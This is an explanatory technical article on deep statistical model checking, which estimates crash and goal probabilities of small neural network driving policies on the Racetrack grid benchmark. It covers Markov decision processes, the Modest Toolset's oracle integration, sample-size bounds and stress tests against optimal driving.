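# Deep statistical model checking of neural network policies on the Racetrack benchmark

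## The Racetrack game, Markov decision processes and statistical model checking

Deep statistical model checking is a method for measuring how well a trained neural network controls a system with random behavior. The analyst lets the network make every decision in a formal model of the system, simulates the model many times, and estimates from the runs how often the system reaches its goal and how often it enters an unsafe state. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and tested it on Racetrack, a grid game in which a car must reach a goal line on a slippery road without hitting a wall.

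Most tools for verifying neural networks check one decision at a time, by establishing whether the output for a single input stays the same when that input changes slightly. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review, describes a typical tool, FANNet, which builds a formal model of a trained network from its weights and computes how much noise the network tolerates. Such a check covers much of what can go wrong in an image classifier. Controllers, however, fail through sequences of decisions, where each decision, together with chance, affects the situation in which the next is made. For example, a car that enters a bend too fast may hit the wall even if it brakes correctly at every later step.

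Accuracy, the usual score in machine learning, is the share of decisions on which a network agrees with an expert, and it has the same limitation. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a grid game with holes in the ice. Suppose a network copies the expert in every state except one, where its action leads into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but if most routes across the lake pass through that state, most games end in the hole.

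Some tools do cover whole runs. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents software that computes which states a physical system can reach while a neural network steers it. Such methods can prove that a system stays safe, which simulation cannot do. Deep statistical model checking provides an estimate with a stated error instead of a proof, but it can handle much larger models.

### The rules of Racetrack

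Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. Martin Gardner described it in his Scientific American column in January 1973, after learning it from the computer scientist Jürg Nievergelt, who had come across it in Switzerland. Players draw a track on squared paper and take turns to move. Each move repeats the player's previous move, changed by at most one square horizontally and one vertically, so a fast car needs several moves to slow down. In *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (1995), Barto, Bradtke and Singh adopted a one-player version with random disturbances as a test problem for learning algorithms. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning have used it ever since.

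The map is a rectangular grid. Each cell is open track, wall, start line or goal line. A position (x, y) and a velocity (dx, dy), counted in cells per step, describe the car completely. It starts at rest on the start line. At every step the driver picks an acceleration (ax, ay), each component of which is −1, 0 or 1, and this gives nine possible actions. The acceleration adds to the velocity, and the new velocity adds to the position:

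dx′ = dx + ax, dy′ = dy + ay

x′ = x + dx′, y′ = y + dy′

Because the road is slippery, the chosen acceleration sometimes has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity. The main studies set the probability of slipping to 20%. Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) set it to 10% in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, which compares two ways of training a driver.

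Suppose a car is at position (5, 5) with velocity (2, 1), and the driver chooses the action (−1, +1). With probability 0.8 the acceleration works, so the velocity becomes (1, 2) and the car lands on (6, 7). With probability 0.2 the car slips, keeps its velocity of (2, 1) and lands on (7, 6). Only the action (0, 0) has a certain outcome, because the velocity stays the same whether or not the car slips.

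A car crashes if it leaves the grid or its path touches a wall. The model approximates the straight line between the old and new positions with a series of cells. It divides the line into as many equal parts as the larger of the two velocity components and rounds each dividing point to the nearest cell. A car that leaves (5, 5) with velocity (3, 1) therefore passes over (6, 5) and (7, 6) before it lands on (8, 6), and a wall on any of these three cells ends the run. An older version of the rule always used the horizontal velocity to set the number of parts, so it checked only a few cells when a car moved fast vertically and slowly horizontally. The car wins if it stops on the goal line or drives through it before crashing, and after that it can no longer crash.

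Three maps recur in the studies. Barto-small and Barto-big are winding tracks named after Barto and colleagues, and Barto-big measures 30 by 33 cells. Ring has two routes to the goal, one through the top of the map and one through the bottom.

The rules of Racetrack vary slightly between sources. *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (2023) also uses the two Barto tracks, but its noise shifts the car's position by one cell, whereas noise in the Saarland model cancels the acceleration. The textbook exercise in Mukund's *Assignment 2* (2019) allows only velocities from 0 to 4 in each direction, so the car can never reverse. A success rate measured on one variant is therefore weak evidence about performance on another.

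All variants are far simpler than real driving. There is one car and no traffic, and the car knows its exact position and speed without sensors. There are no speed limits and no fuel gauge, the road surface is the same everywhere, and time and space are divided into coarse steps. In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues divide automated driving into perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do, and choosing a manoeuvre given the risks. Racetrack isolates the last of these, so a crash can only come from a poor choice of action or bad luck with the road, not from a misread camera image. They call Racetrack a toy example but defend it as a laboratory because the rules are exact, the maps can grow, and researchers can add the missing features one by one.

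### Markov decision processes and policies

In formal terms, each map together with a slip probability defines a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent picks an action in each state and chance then picks the next state from known probabilities. An MDP consists of

- a finite set of states S, with an initial state s₀;
- a finite set of actions A, of which a non-empty subset A(s) is available in state s;
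- a transition function T, which gives for each state s and available action a the probability T(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′.

A state in Racetrack consists of the car's position and velocity, plus two markers for whether the car has crashed or reached the goal. In the worked step above, s is the state with position (5, 5) and velocity (2, 1), and a is the action (−1, +1). The transition function T(s, a, s′) is 0.8 when s′ is the state with position (6, 7) and velocity (1, 2), and 0.2 when s′ is the state with position (7, 6) and velocity (2, 1).

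An MDP does not specify which action the agent takes. Verification researchers call this open choice nondeterminism and distinguish it from chance because it has no probabilities attached. A policy π resolves the choice by assigning to each state s one available action π(s). Verification researchers also call a policy a scheduler, strategy or adversary. More general policies may depend on the history of the run or choose actions at random, but the networks in the main studies always choose the same action in the same state.

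Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain, a purely random process that moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = T(s, π(s), s′).

Questions about a driver now become questions about this chain, and the ones that matter most for Racetrack concern reachability: with what probability does the chain, started in state s, ever enter a given set of states G? Write p(s) for that probability. It equals 1 if s already lies in G and 0 if no path leads from s to G. For every other state it is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

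p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all next states s′.

p(s) is the goal probability when G is the goal line and every crash ends the run, and the crash probability when G is the set of crashed states. The two need not add up to 1, because a car that stands still or drives in circles forever neither reaches the goal nor crashes. The goal probability is therefore the more demanding measure.

A small calculation shows how risk builds up over several steps. Suppose a car heads straight for a wall at three cells per step, with three free cells in front of it, and the policy brakes at every step. If no brake fails, the car moves two cells, then one, and stops just short of the wall. A slip at any of the three steps makes it crash, so with a slip probability of 20% it survives with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If the policy had begun to brake with six free cells ahead, the same equation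 gives about 86%. In both cases the policy brakes as well as it can, so a check of single decisions in the final stretch would find no fault with either. The difference in survival comes from the earlier decision about when to start braking.

### Exact and statistical model checking

Model checking automatically checks whether a formal model satisfies a precisely stated property. There are two main ways to check models with probabilities.

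Probabilistic model checking computes the probability numerically, often by value iteration. The program stores a value for every state, initially 1 for states in G and 0 for all others, and applies the averaging equation to all states repeatedly until the values settle. Value iteration also works without a given policy. The program then computes the average for each available action and keeps the largest, so the values approach the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Keeping the smallest gives the lowest probability. On Racetrack, the highest probability is that of a perfect driver reaching the goal, and any trained network can be compared with it.

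Exact model checking can take a lot of memory because the program needs the whole state space, and the number of states multiplies with every variable in the model. This is known as the state explosion problem. Barto-big has fewer than a thousand cells, but its model has millions of states. Exact checking also works for a trained network as long as the induced chain is small enough. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) uses the tool COOL-MC, which builds that chain step by step and leaves out states the policy never reaches. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to networks that choose among actions at random, by including every action that has a probability above zero. Leaving out unreached states can save a lot of memory, but the program still has to store the rest.

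Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates the probability that a property holds by simulation instead of calculating it. The program repeatedly simulates the model from the initial state and records whether each run satisfies the property. If 8,300 of 10,000 runs reach the goal line, the estimate of the goal probability is 0.83, and standard statistics bound the error. The program stores only the current state and a running count, so its memory use does not grow with the state space. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STMC*, reported on a statistical model checker that handled models of up to 10¹⁴ states, far more than a table of values could hold. SMC can be slow, especially for rare events. If a crash happens once in a million runs, estimating its probability accurately takes many millions of runs.

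Unlike numerical checking, simulation also needs a way to select one action whenever a run reaches a state with nine available. Several statistical model checkers choose uniformly at random. They then correctly estimate the results for a driver who accelerates at random, which on Racetrack reaches the goal with a probability below 0.1 from almost everywhere except right next to the goal line. That probability does not measure how safely anyone could drive the track. Every result of statistical model checking on an MDP applies to one particular policy, so its usefulness depends on whether that policy is of interest.

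Deep statistical model checking uses the trained network as the policy. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network and carries out the action it returns. The method doesn't require analysing the network's internals, and the network's size affects only how long each evaluation takes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method does require a formal, executable model of the task. Racetrack's rules supply this model, but somebody would have to write one for a real road, and the estimates would be only as good as that model.

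### The networks and how they learn

Most of the studies use the same small network design. A separate network is trained for each map, and its input consists of 15 numbers:

- the position (two numbers) and the velocity (two);
- the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, which are the directions of the eight accelerations other than (0, 0);
- the horizontal and the vertical distance to the goal, and the sum of the two.

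Position and velocity alone would identify the state. The other eleven numbers can be computed from them and the map, and including them means the network doesn't have to infer the shape of the track from coordinates. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each and an output layer of nine units, one per action. The car takes the action with the highest output. Every unit is connected to all units of the layer before, which gives 5,769 adjustable weights, a very small number by the standards of current AI.

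The main studies train the network with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error rather than from an expert's examples, as imitation learning does. Deep Q-learning maximises the expected return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ = 0.99 gives later rewards less weight. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, between −50 and −20 for a crash, depending on the study, and 0 for any other step. Each of the network's nine outputs estimates Q(s, a), the return if the car takes action a in state s and the best-rated action at every later step. The training program drives the car through simulated runs, usually taking the best-rated action but occasionally a random one to explore. It stores the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ for each step. It then draws stored steps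 at random and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the nine actions a′ and an older copy of the network supplies the values. These updates spread information about the goal backwards from the last step before the goal line to earlier steps.

The rewards are a compromise between expressing the goal of the race and making training work. With a higher penalty for crashing, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a lower one they learned to crash early. In their comparison with imitation learning, Gros and colleagues also tried a small penalty for every step, the most direct way to express the goal of finishing fast, but training then converged very poorly.

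A network with a high return can therefore still be unsafe. For example, a cautious policy might always reach the goal in 40 steps, while a bold one reaches it in 20 steps in 90% of runs and crashes on the twentieth step in the rest. With a crash penalty of 50, the expected return is about 67.6 for the cautious policy and about 70.2 for the bold one, so deep Q-learning would favour the bold policy.

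## How a neural network is run inside the Modest Toolset

Deep statistical model checking connects a trained network to a formal model through a simulator. Klauck's doctoral thesis, *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (2022), explains the connection in detail. Klauck, who co-authored the paper that introduced the method, implemented it in the Modest Toolset, a collection of programs for modelling and analysing systems with random behavior.

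### From a network to a Markov chain

Formally, the network is an action oracle, an external procedure σ: S → A that takes a state of the MDP and returns an action. A decision tree or a hand-written program could replace the network.

An action oracle differs from a policy only in that it may return any action in A, while a policy must choose from A(s), the actions available in state s. A network has one output per action in every state, and ordinary training does not prevent the highest output from belonging to an unavailable action. For example, a model of the textbook version of Racetrack in which velocities stay between 0 and 4 could make the action +1 unavailable to a car already moving at speed 4, but a network could still choose it.

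Klauck calls a state s stalled under σ if σ(s) is not in A(s). The original model gives no next state for this case, so the construction adds one. It extends the MDP with a new state ‡ and a new action †, which is available everywhere and leads to ‡ with probability 1. In ‡ itself, † is the only action, so a run that arrives there never leaves. The oracle and the extended MDP together define a Markov chain with these transition probabilities:

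- P(s, s′) = T(s, σ(s), s′) if σ(s) is available in s;
- P(s, ‡) = 1 if s is stalled;
- P(‡, ‡) = 1.

Gros and colleagues call the network a "determinizer" because it replaces every open choice in the MDP with a fixed one. Each choice it makes depends only on the current state, so the chain has the same states as the MDP plus ‡. A controller whose choices also depended on earlier states would need a larger chain, with a separate state for every possible history.

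A simpler way to handle unavailable actions is to skip them and take the available action with the highest output. Klauck decides against this because the analysis is meant to measure the network's quality, and choosing an impossible action is a defect that skipping would hide. Building the restriction into the network is also difficult. Even for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, the necessary constraints lead to non-convex optimisation problems, in which a training algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution.

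The two treatments can give quite different probabilities. Suppose a network reaches the goal in 70% of runs, crashes in 10% and stalls in 20%. The construction with ‡ yields a goal probability of 0.7 and a crash probability of 0.1, since ‡ is neither a goal nor a crash. If the simulator skipped unavailable actions, the stalled runs would continue, and the goal probability could be between 0.7 and 0.9. This second probability would be more useful for a controller deployed with the same filter. Stalling can also make a network look safer than it is if the analyst checks only the crash probability.

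Both treatments of stalling would give the same estimates on Racetrack, because a network cannot stall there. In Klauck's model, the car can choose any of the nine accelerations at every step, whatever its position and velocity, until it crashes or reaches the goal. The Racetrack experiments therefore do not test how the method handles stalling.

### The Racetrack model in JANI

The simulator reads the MDP from a file in JANI, a format for probabilistic models that several model checkers share. A JANI file describes one or more automata, the variables, and the properties to check. Each automaton consists of locations and the edges between them. An edge can have a condition on the variables and a list of destinations with probabilities, and each destination can assign new values to the variables. Two automata can exchange information by taking edges at the same time.

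The Racetrack file stores the map as a constant two-dimensional array with one entry per cell. The files for Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring differ only in this array. Two automata encode the rules of the game, one for the vehicle and one for the collision check.

The vehicle automaton stores the car's position and velocity in four bounded integer variables and has two Boolean variables, *crashed* and *goal*. Nine edges leave its initial location, one per acceleration, and the network chooses among them. Once the acceleration has succeeded or failed, the automaton sends the car's current position and intended next position to the collision check and waits for a reply.

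The collision-check automaton first tests whether the intended position lies on the map. If so, the automaton looks up each cell on the path in the array, in order. It sends "crash" or "goal" as soon as it finds a wall or a goal cell, and "valid" if it finds neither. After "valid", the vehicle automaton moves the car and returns to its initial location for the next decision. After "crash" or "goal", it enters a terminal location, where the car can make no further moves.

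Klauck defines the path by five cases, which depend on whether each velocity component is zero and which one is larger. They amount to the rounding rule described earlier, which fits into a single formula. If the car leaves (x, y) with the new velocity (dx, dy), let n be the larger of |dx| and |dy|. For a moving car, the i-th cell on the path is

(round(x + i · dx/n), round(y + i · dy/n)), for i = 1, …, n.

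The older rule, which Barto and colleagues used, sets n = dx instead. For a car that leaves (5, 5) with velocity (1, 3), the corrected rule checks (5, 6), (6, 7) and (6, 8). The older rule checks only the landing cell (6, 8), so the car can pass through a wall at (5, 6) or (6, 7). The same driver can therefore have a lower crash probability under the older rule, which is a reason not to compare figures across the two versions.

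### The Oracle option in modes

The statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset is called modes. When a simulation reaches a state with several available actions, a setting determines what modes does next. Two settings existed before deep statistical model checking. Uniform picks one of the actions at random with equal probability, and Strict stops the simulation. The new setting, Oracle, passes the current state to an external procedure and continues with the action it returns. The rest of modes works as before, including its statistical methods and its ability to spread runs over several processor cores.

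The Modest Toolset is mainly written in C#, but the standard software for neural networks works with languages such as Python. Klauck's solution is to train the networks in Python, because training takes a great deal of computation and needs highly optimised software. A script then exports the weights to a file, which modes reads to rebuild the network and evaluate it in C#. This is practical because using a trained network takes only simple arithmetic. One decision of the Racetrack network takes 15 · 64 + 64 · 64 + 64 · 9 = 5,632 multiplications, along with some additions and a step in each hidden unit that replaces a negative result with zero.

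Rebuilding the network could introduce errors. The estimates describe the original network only if the copy chooses the same action in every state, and a rounding difference could change the choice when two outputs are almost equal. A later version of the tool makes such differences less likely by using TorchSharp, which gives C# programs access to the library behind PyTorch, a Python package for training networks. Klauck made the change for convenience and reports that the speed of the analysis stayed the same.

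The later version also provides two separate settings. NN loads a neural network from a file, while Oracle now connects to any program, in any programming language, that can receive a state and return an action. In both cases, the user specifies which automaton the controller drives. If other automata also have open choices, the tool resolves them uniformly at random. The estimate then describes the controller in a randomly behaving environment, which may be much easier than the worst case. Racetrack avoids this complication because its collision check follows fixed rules and has no open choices.

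Gros and colleagues published the version of modes with the Oracle setting, the training scripts, the weights of the final networks and the experiment logs, so other researchers can repeat the analysis on the same networks. They can also run mcsta, the toolset's exact model checker, on the JANI file without a network to compute how well the best possible driver would do.

### From a start cell to an estimate

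The two main properties have short definitions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds:

- The crash probability is the probability of ◇ *crashed*, which means that *crashed* becomes true at some point.
- The goal probability is the probability of ¬*crashed* U *goal*, which means that *goal* becomes true at some point and *crashed* stays false until then.

In this model a crash ends the run, so the simpler formula ◇ *goal* would give the same probability of reaching the goal. The longer formula would still have the intended meaning in a model where the car could drive on after a crash.

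Neither formula contains a time limit, and no finite simulation can establish by waiting that an idling car will never crash or reach the goal. Klauck therefore limits each run to 10,000 steps. The full procedure for one cell is as follows:

1. Choose a start cell, an error bound ε and an error chance κ. Put the car on the cell with velocity (0, 0) and set *crashed* and *goal* to false.
2. Give the network the 15 values that describe the current state, and select the acceleration with the highest output.
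3. If the model does not offer this action, move to ‡ and end the run. This never happens on Racetrack.
4. With probability 0.8, add the acceleration to the velocity. With probability 0.2, leave the velocity unchanged.
5. Check the cells on the path. Set *crashed* to true if the car leaves the map or meets a wall first, and set *goal* to true if it meets the goal line first.
6. If either variable is now true, or the run has reached 10,000 steps, end the run. Record 1 if it satisfied the property and 0 if it did not. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
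7. Repeat the simulation from the same cell with new random numbers until the statistical method has enough runs.
8. Report the share of runs with a recorded 1 as the estimate for this cell.

A single run gives a result for each of the two properties. To produce a probability map, the analyst repeats the procedure for every free cell of the track.

Step 6 counts a run that reaches the limit as a failure to reach the goal, and also as a run without a crash. This requires a special option in modes, which otherwise aborts the simulation when a run reaches the limit with a property still undecided. The option treats such a run as if it had entered a dead end from which the goal is unreachable. Klauck recommends checking what this means for the model being analyzed, but does not specify whether the published Racetrack experiments used the option. They probably did, since otherwise the analysis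 would have aborted for any cell where the network idles.

The estimate is then the probability of reaching the goal within 10,000 steps. This can be lower than the probability without a limit, but the difference should be negligible on maps of this size, because a competent driver needs only a few dozen steps. A car at rest whose network selects (0, 0) will never move, because a slip changes nothing and the network keeps selecting the same action.

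### How many runs an estimate needs

An estimate from random runs can be wrong by chance, so the guarantee limits the probability of an error above a given size. Let p be the probability that a run from the chosen cell satisfies the property. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i satisfies the property and 0 otherwise, and let p̂ be the average of X₁, …, Xₙ. The number of runs n must be large enough that p̂ differs from p by more than ε with probability at most κ.

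Consider first the chance of an overestimate. For every positive number λ, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λ((X₁ − p) + … + (Xₙ − p)))].

Since the runs are independent, the expected value on the right is a product of n equal factors, one for each run. Hoeffding's lemma states that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) when the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This expression is smallest for λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound applies to underestimates, so

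P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most κ if

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) uses this formula to set the number of runs before the simulation begins. In statistical model checking, the formula is usually called the Okamoto bound. The main Racetrack studies use ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, for which it gives ln(40)/0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough.

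| Error bound ε | Error chance κ | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 73,778 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 |

Greater confidence requires far fewer extra runs than greater precision. Reducing the error chance from 5% to 1% increases the number of runs by less than half, while halving the error bound quadruples it. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or on the network, so the same 18,445 runs are enough for a map of any size, although each run may take longer on a larger map.

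The error bound is absolute, so the estimates are less informative about small risks. If a cell's estimated crash probability is 0.002, the true value could be as high as 0.012, six times the estimate, and still be within the bound.

The Racetrack studies probably did not use the fixed number of 18,445 runs. Klauck reports the error bound and the error chance without naming the statistical method. But the number of runs differed from cell to cell, and the Okamoto bound would have required the same number for every cell. The studies must therefore have used a method that determines during the simulation when to stop.

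According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), modes offers Chen's methods, the Chow-Robbins approach and the sequential probability ratio test, among others, in addition to the Okamoto bound. Either of the first two could explain the varying run counts. The sequential probability ratio test checks whether a probability lies above or below a threshold, so it would not by itself produce an estimate with an error of at most 0.01.

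*smc.rs*, a source file on Docs.rs that cites a paper on modes, contains an example of a rule that adapts the number of runs to the results. Apart from a small correction, the rule multiplies the Okamoto bound by 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the current estimate. It requires about 18,400 runs at an estimate of 0.5 but only about 7,000 at 0.9, so cells where nearly every run ends the same way need fewer runs. The Racetrack run counts are consistent with this rule but do not prove that modes used it in those experiments.

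Stopping early can weaken the guarantee. Budde and colleagues (2025) call a statistical model checker sound if it returns an interval no wider than 2ε that contains the true value with a probability above the chosen level. The Okamoto bound meets this standard, but not every stopping rule does. The 95% confidence stated for the Racetrack estimates therefore depends partly on a method that the studies do not name.

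### One cell and the whole map

The guarantee of accuracy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, not to the entire probability map. Barto-big has 30 × 33 = 990 cells, and each estimate may be wrong with probability 0.05, so a map could have about 50 wrong cells on average.

The Okamoto bound is conservative, so with the fixed number of runs, fewer cells should have errors above 0.01 than the bound allows. For a cell with a true probability of 0.5, the standard deviation of an estimate from 18,445 runs is about 0.0037. The probability of an error above 0.01 is then about 0.7%, which corresponds to six or seven cells on a map of 990. A method that stops early needs fewer runs but has a smaller safety margin.

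An analyst who wants a guarantee for all cells at once can use the union bound. The probability that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error chances. To keep this sum at 0.05 for 990 cells, each cell may have an error chance of only 0.05/990, and the required number of runs becomes

n ≥ ln(2 · 990/0.05) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 52,900.

This is almost three times the number for a single cell. Some of the 990 cells are walls and need no estimate, so the number actually needed is slightly lower. Doubling the number of cells on the map adds only about 3,500 runs per cell.

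Whether the stronger guarantee is necessary depends on the question. Suppose the map shows a block of 30 neighbouring cells with goal probabilities below 0.25, surrounded by cells above 0.9. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the simulator draws new runs for every cell, and all 30 estimates would have to be far off in the same direction. The stronger guarantee is more useful when an analyst picks out the single worst cell on a map, because the highest of 990 estimated crash probabilities tends to be too high by chance. The union bound accounts for this selection, but the per-cell guarantee does not.

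Estimating only the average goal probability over the map takes far fewer runs. The simulator could start each run from a random free cell, and 18,445 runs in total would estimate the average to within 0.01. However, the average would hide a dangerous corner that a probability map can show.

Even a map with a guarantee for every cell covers only a small part of the model. All its runs start with the car at rest, while the car is moving in most of the millions of states on Barto-big. The runs reach some of these states, but only those that the network's own driving leads to. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the map how the network would handle a car that someone else had already brought up to speed. The analyst could estimate the goal probability from such a state in the same way, but would need a separate set of runs for each one.

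### What the guarantee assumes

The error bound covers only the randomness of the simulation and assumes that the model is right. In the braking example from the previous section, the car that brakes late survives with a probability of about 0.51. If the real road had a slip probability of 25% instead of 20%, the car's survival probability would be 0.75³, or about 0.42. The difference of 0.09 is nine times the error bound, and more runs of the wrong model would not reduce it. The model also treats slips as independent, but on a real road, a car that has just slipped on ice may well be more likely to slip again at the next step.

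The simulator also needs the complete state of the model, and in the Racetrack experiments the network receives accurate information about it too. In principle, a controller could receive less. Klauck notes that the input may consist of only the relevant parts of the state, and the later version of the tool lets the user choose which variables the network receives. A noisy sensor would be harder to include, because someone would have to add its errors to the model with the correct probabilities for the estimates to account for them.

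Finally, the network must accept states as input in the form the model stores them. A network that drives from camera images would need an additional function that turns each state into a realistic picture, which Klauck leaves to future work. Image segmentation, a technique from research on automated driving, offers a way around this problem because it can reduce a camera image to a description of the objects in it. Deep statistical model checking could then test the network that makes decisions from this description. Its estimates would still leave out crashes caused by objects missed in segmentation, unless the model included such errors.

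## Testing trained networks on three tracks, on slippery roads and against optimal driving

Gros and colleagues built their first case study around an acceptance test, in which an engineer must decide whether to approve a driving network that another team trained. The engineer has the network's weights, a JANI model of the track and a list of requirements, but had no influence on the training. The study covers the three standard tracks at the usual slip probability of 20%, and then Barto-big again on a much more slippery road.

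The engineer can choose requirements that played no part in training. Klauck lists candidates such as the probability of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, the expected number of steps, and the risk of stalling. The case study uses the crash and goal probabilities and sets no threshold for passing. Klauck notes that highly critical software often has to meet much stricter limits than these networks do. The group wanted to illustrate the method and did not try to make the networks as good as possible.

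### Reward in training and probability in the test

For each track, the group tested the network with the highest return in training. As the first section showed, a fast, risky driver can get a higher return than a slow, safe one.

Suppose again that a driver can choose between a safe route of 40 steps and a risky route of 20. The safe route has a return of 100 · 0.99³⁹ ≈ 67.6. The risky route has a return of 100 · 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 82.6 if the car arrives. If it crashes on the tenth step instead, with a penalty of 50, the return is −50 · 0.99⁹ ≈ −45.7. Let q be the crash probability on the risky route. Its expected return is then

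(1 − q) · 82.6 − q · 45.7,

which is higher than 67.6 as long as q is below 15.0/128.3, or about 12%. A driver that maximises the return would therefore accept a crash risk of 11% to save 20 steps. With a penalty of 20, the lowest that the group used, the limit rises to about 15%. To bring it down to 1%, the penalty would have to be about 1,560, and the group had already found that penalties above 50 taught the networks to stand still or drive in circles.

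In a master's thesis at Saarland University, Meerkamp tried the obvious remedy of training on the goal probability itself. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discount, so the expected return equaled the goal probability. On Barto-small with a slip probability of 50%, the network learned to drive reasonably well but then lost the skill over a few thousand training runs, ending with a goal probability close to zero from every cell.

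Meerkamp attributes the collapse to the values the network must learn. Without a discount, a cell next to the goal has only a slightly higher value than a cell far away, and several actions in the same state have almost the same value. Small errors in the network's estimates then determine which action has the highest output. In one run without slipping, a car that started one cell from the goal line drove away from it. Meerkamp also tried forbidding the car to return to an earlier state, repeat an action in the same state, or revisit a position, but the network still collapsed each time.

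Discounting helps the network learn, but it also rewards speed, which may not matter to the engineer. In Meerkamp's view, a driver that cared only about reaching the goal would have no reason to go faster than one cell per step. The acceptance test has to measure the probability of reaching the goal separately because training the network directly on that probability did not work.

### Crash probabilities on the three tracks

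The group estimated the probability of a crash when the car starts at rest, for every free cell on the track. The slip probability was 20%, as it had been in training, where runs started anywhere on the track. The maps of the results use eight colours, with boundaries at 0.002, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

On Barto-small, the crash probability is mostly below 0.1 but relatively high in the left turn before the goal. The group's descriptions of the results on the other two maps differ. In one, the crash probability is above 0.5 on significant parts of both Barto-big and Ring. Klauck reports that it is above 0.25 on significant parts of Ring, which is compatible with the first description, but mostly below 0.1 on Barto-big, which is hard to reconcile with it.

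Klauck's description of Barto-big fits better with the other results. She compares the crash map with a map of goal probabilities for the same network and finds many cells in the first half of the track where both probabilities are low. From these cells, the car stands still or drives in circles. On Barto-small and Ring, by contrast, the crash probability is high where the goal probability is low and vice versa, so nearly every run ends in a crash or at the goal.

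On either description, the network fails to reach the goal from much of the first half of Barto-big, so it is unsuitable if the car needs to arrive. If Klauck is right, an engineer who tested only the crash probability could still approve it.

Idling is also a poor choice under the training reward, unless the driver is very bad. A car that idles forever has a return of 0. Suppose it instead tries a route on which it either reaches the goal in 40 steps or crashes on the tenth. With a crash penalty of 50, the expected return is positive if the chance of success is above 45.7/(67.6 + 45.7), or about 40%. A perfect driver on Barto-big succeeds much more often than that, even on a far more slippery road, so the idling is a failure of learning.

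The crash probability generally rises with distance from the goal. It would rise even if the network drove equally well everywhere, because a car that starts farther away has more opportunities to crash. For example, if a track had five bends and the car had a 5% chance of crashing in each, the crash probability would be 5% before the last bend and about 23% before the first. The left turn on Barto-small is more informative because it departs from this trend, which gives the engineer a specific place to investigate.

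### A road with 50% slip

For the stress test, the group raised the slip probability on Barto-big from 20% to 50% and left the network unchanged, to see whether it could handle a more slippery road than the one it was trained on. This time they measured the probability of reaching the goal, so a car could not score well by idling.

In the braking example from the first section, a car brakes from three cells per step with six free cells ahead. Raising the slip probability from 20% to 50% reduces the share of runs in which it stops in time from about 86% to 39%, and the car would need 14 free cells to get back to 86%. A driver can compensate by going more slowly. At one cell per step with six free cells ahead, a braking car crashes only if it slips seven times in a row, which at a 50% slip probability has a probability of 0.5⁷, or less than 1%.

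The network cannot make this adjustment because none of its 15 inputs contains the slip probability, so it chooses the same acceleration in a given state on both roads. In the stress test, its probability of reaching the goal was low across much of the track. The network's choices could be the cause, but even a perfect driver might crash often on a road this slippery. To distinguish these explanations, the group used the exact model checker mcsta to compute the highest possible goal probability from each cell.

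mcsta uses value iteration, which the first section described. For a car that is still driving on the 50% road, each round updates the value v(s) of its state as follows:

v(s) ← 0.5 · v(s₀) + 0.5 · max v(sₐ).

Here s₀ is the state that follows if the car slips, sₐ is the state that follows if acceleration a takes effect, and the maximum is over the nine accelerations. A slip has the same result whichever acceleration the driver chooses, so only the second term depends on the choice. After k rounds, a state's value is the highest probability any driver could have of reaching the goal from it within k steps.

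The network matched optimal driving only near the goal line. Elsewhere it was clearly less likely to reach the goal, and Gros and colleagues concluded that it had failed the stress test.

For each cell, the comparison divides the network's probability of failure into a part that no driver could avoid and a part due to the network's choices. Suppose an optimal driver reaches the goal from a cell with probability 0.97 and the network does so with probability 0.40. The network's 0.60 probability of failure then consists of 0.03 that is unavoidable and 0.57 due to its choices. Without the optimum, the engineer might attribute the whole 0.60 to the network or to the slippery road.

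The optimal goal probability also matters when an engineer compares tracks. Meerkamp computed it for a slip probability of 50% and averaged it over all starting cells. The average was 98.9% on Barto-big and 95.4% on Barto-small, so the smaller track is more dangerous for a perfect driver on a very slippery road. A network with a goal probability of 95% would be close to optimal on Barto-small, but most of its failures on Barto-big would be avoidable.

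### Which failures the stress test explains

The network's lack of training at 50% slip only partly explains why it drives worse there than at 20%. In one area near the start line, its probability of reaching the goal was already below 25% at 20% slip, the level it had trained on.

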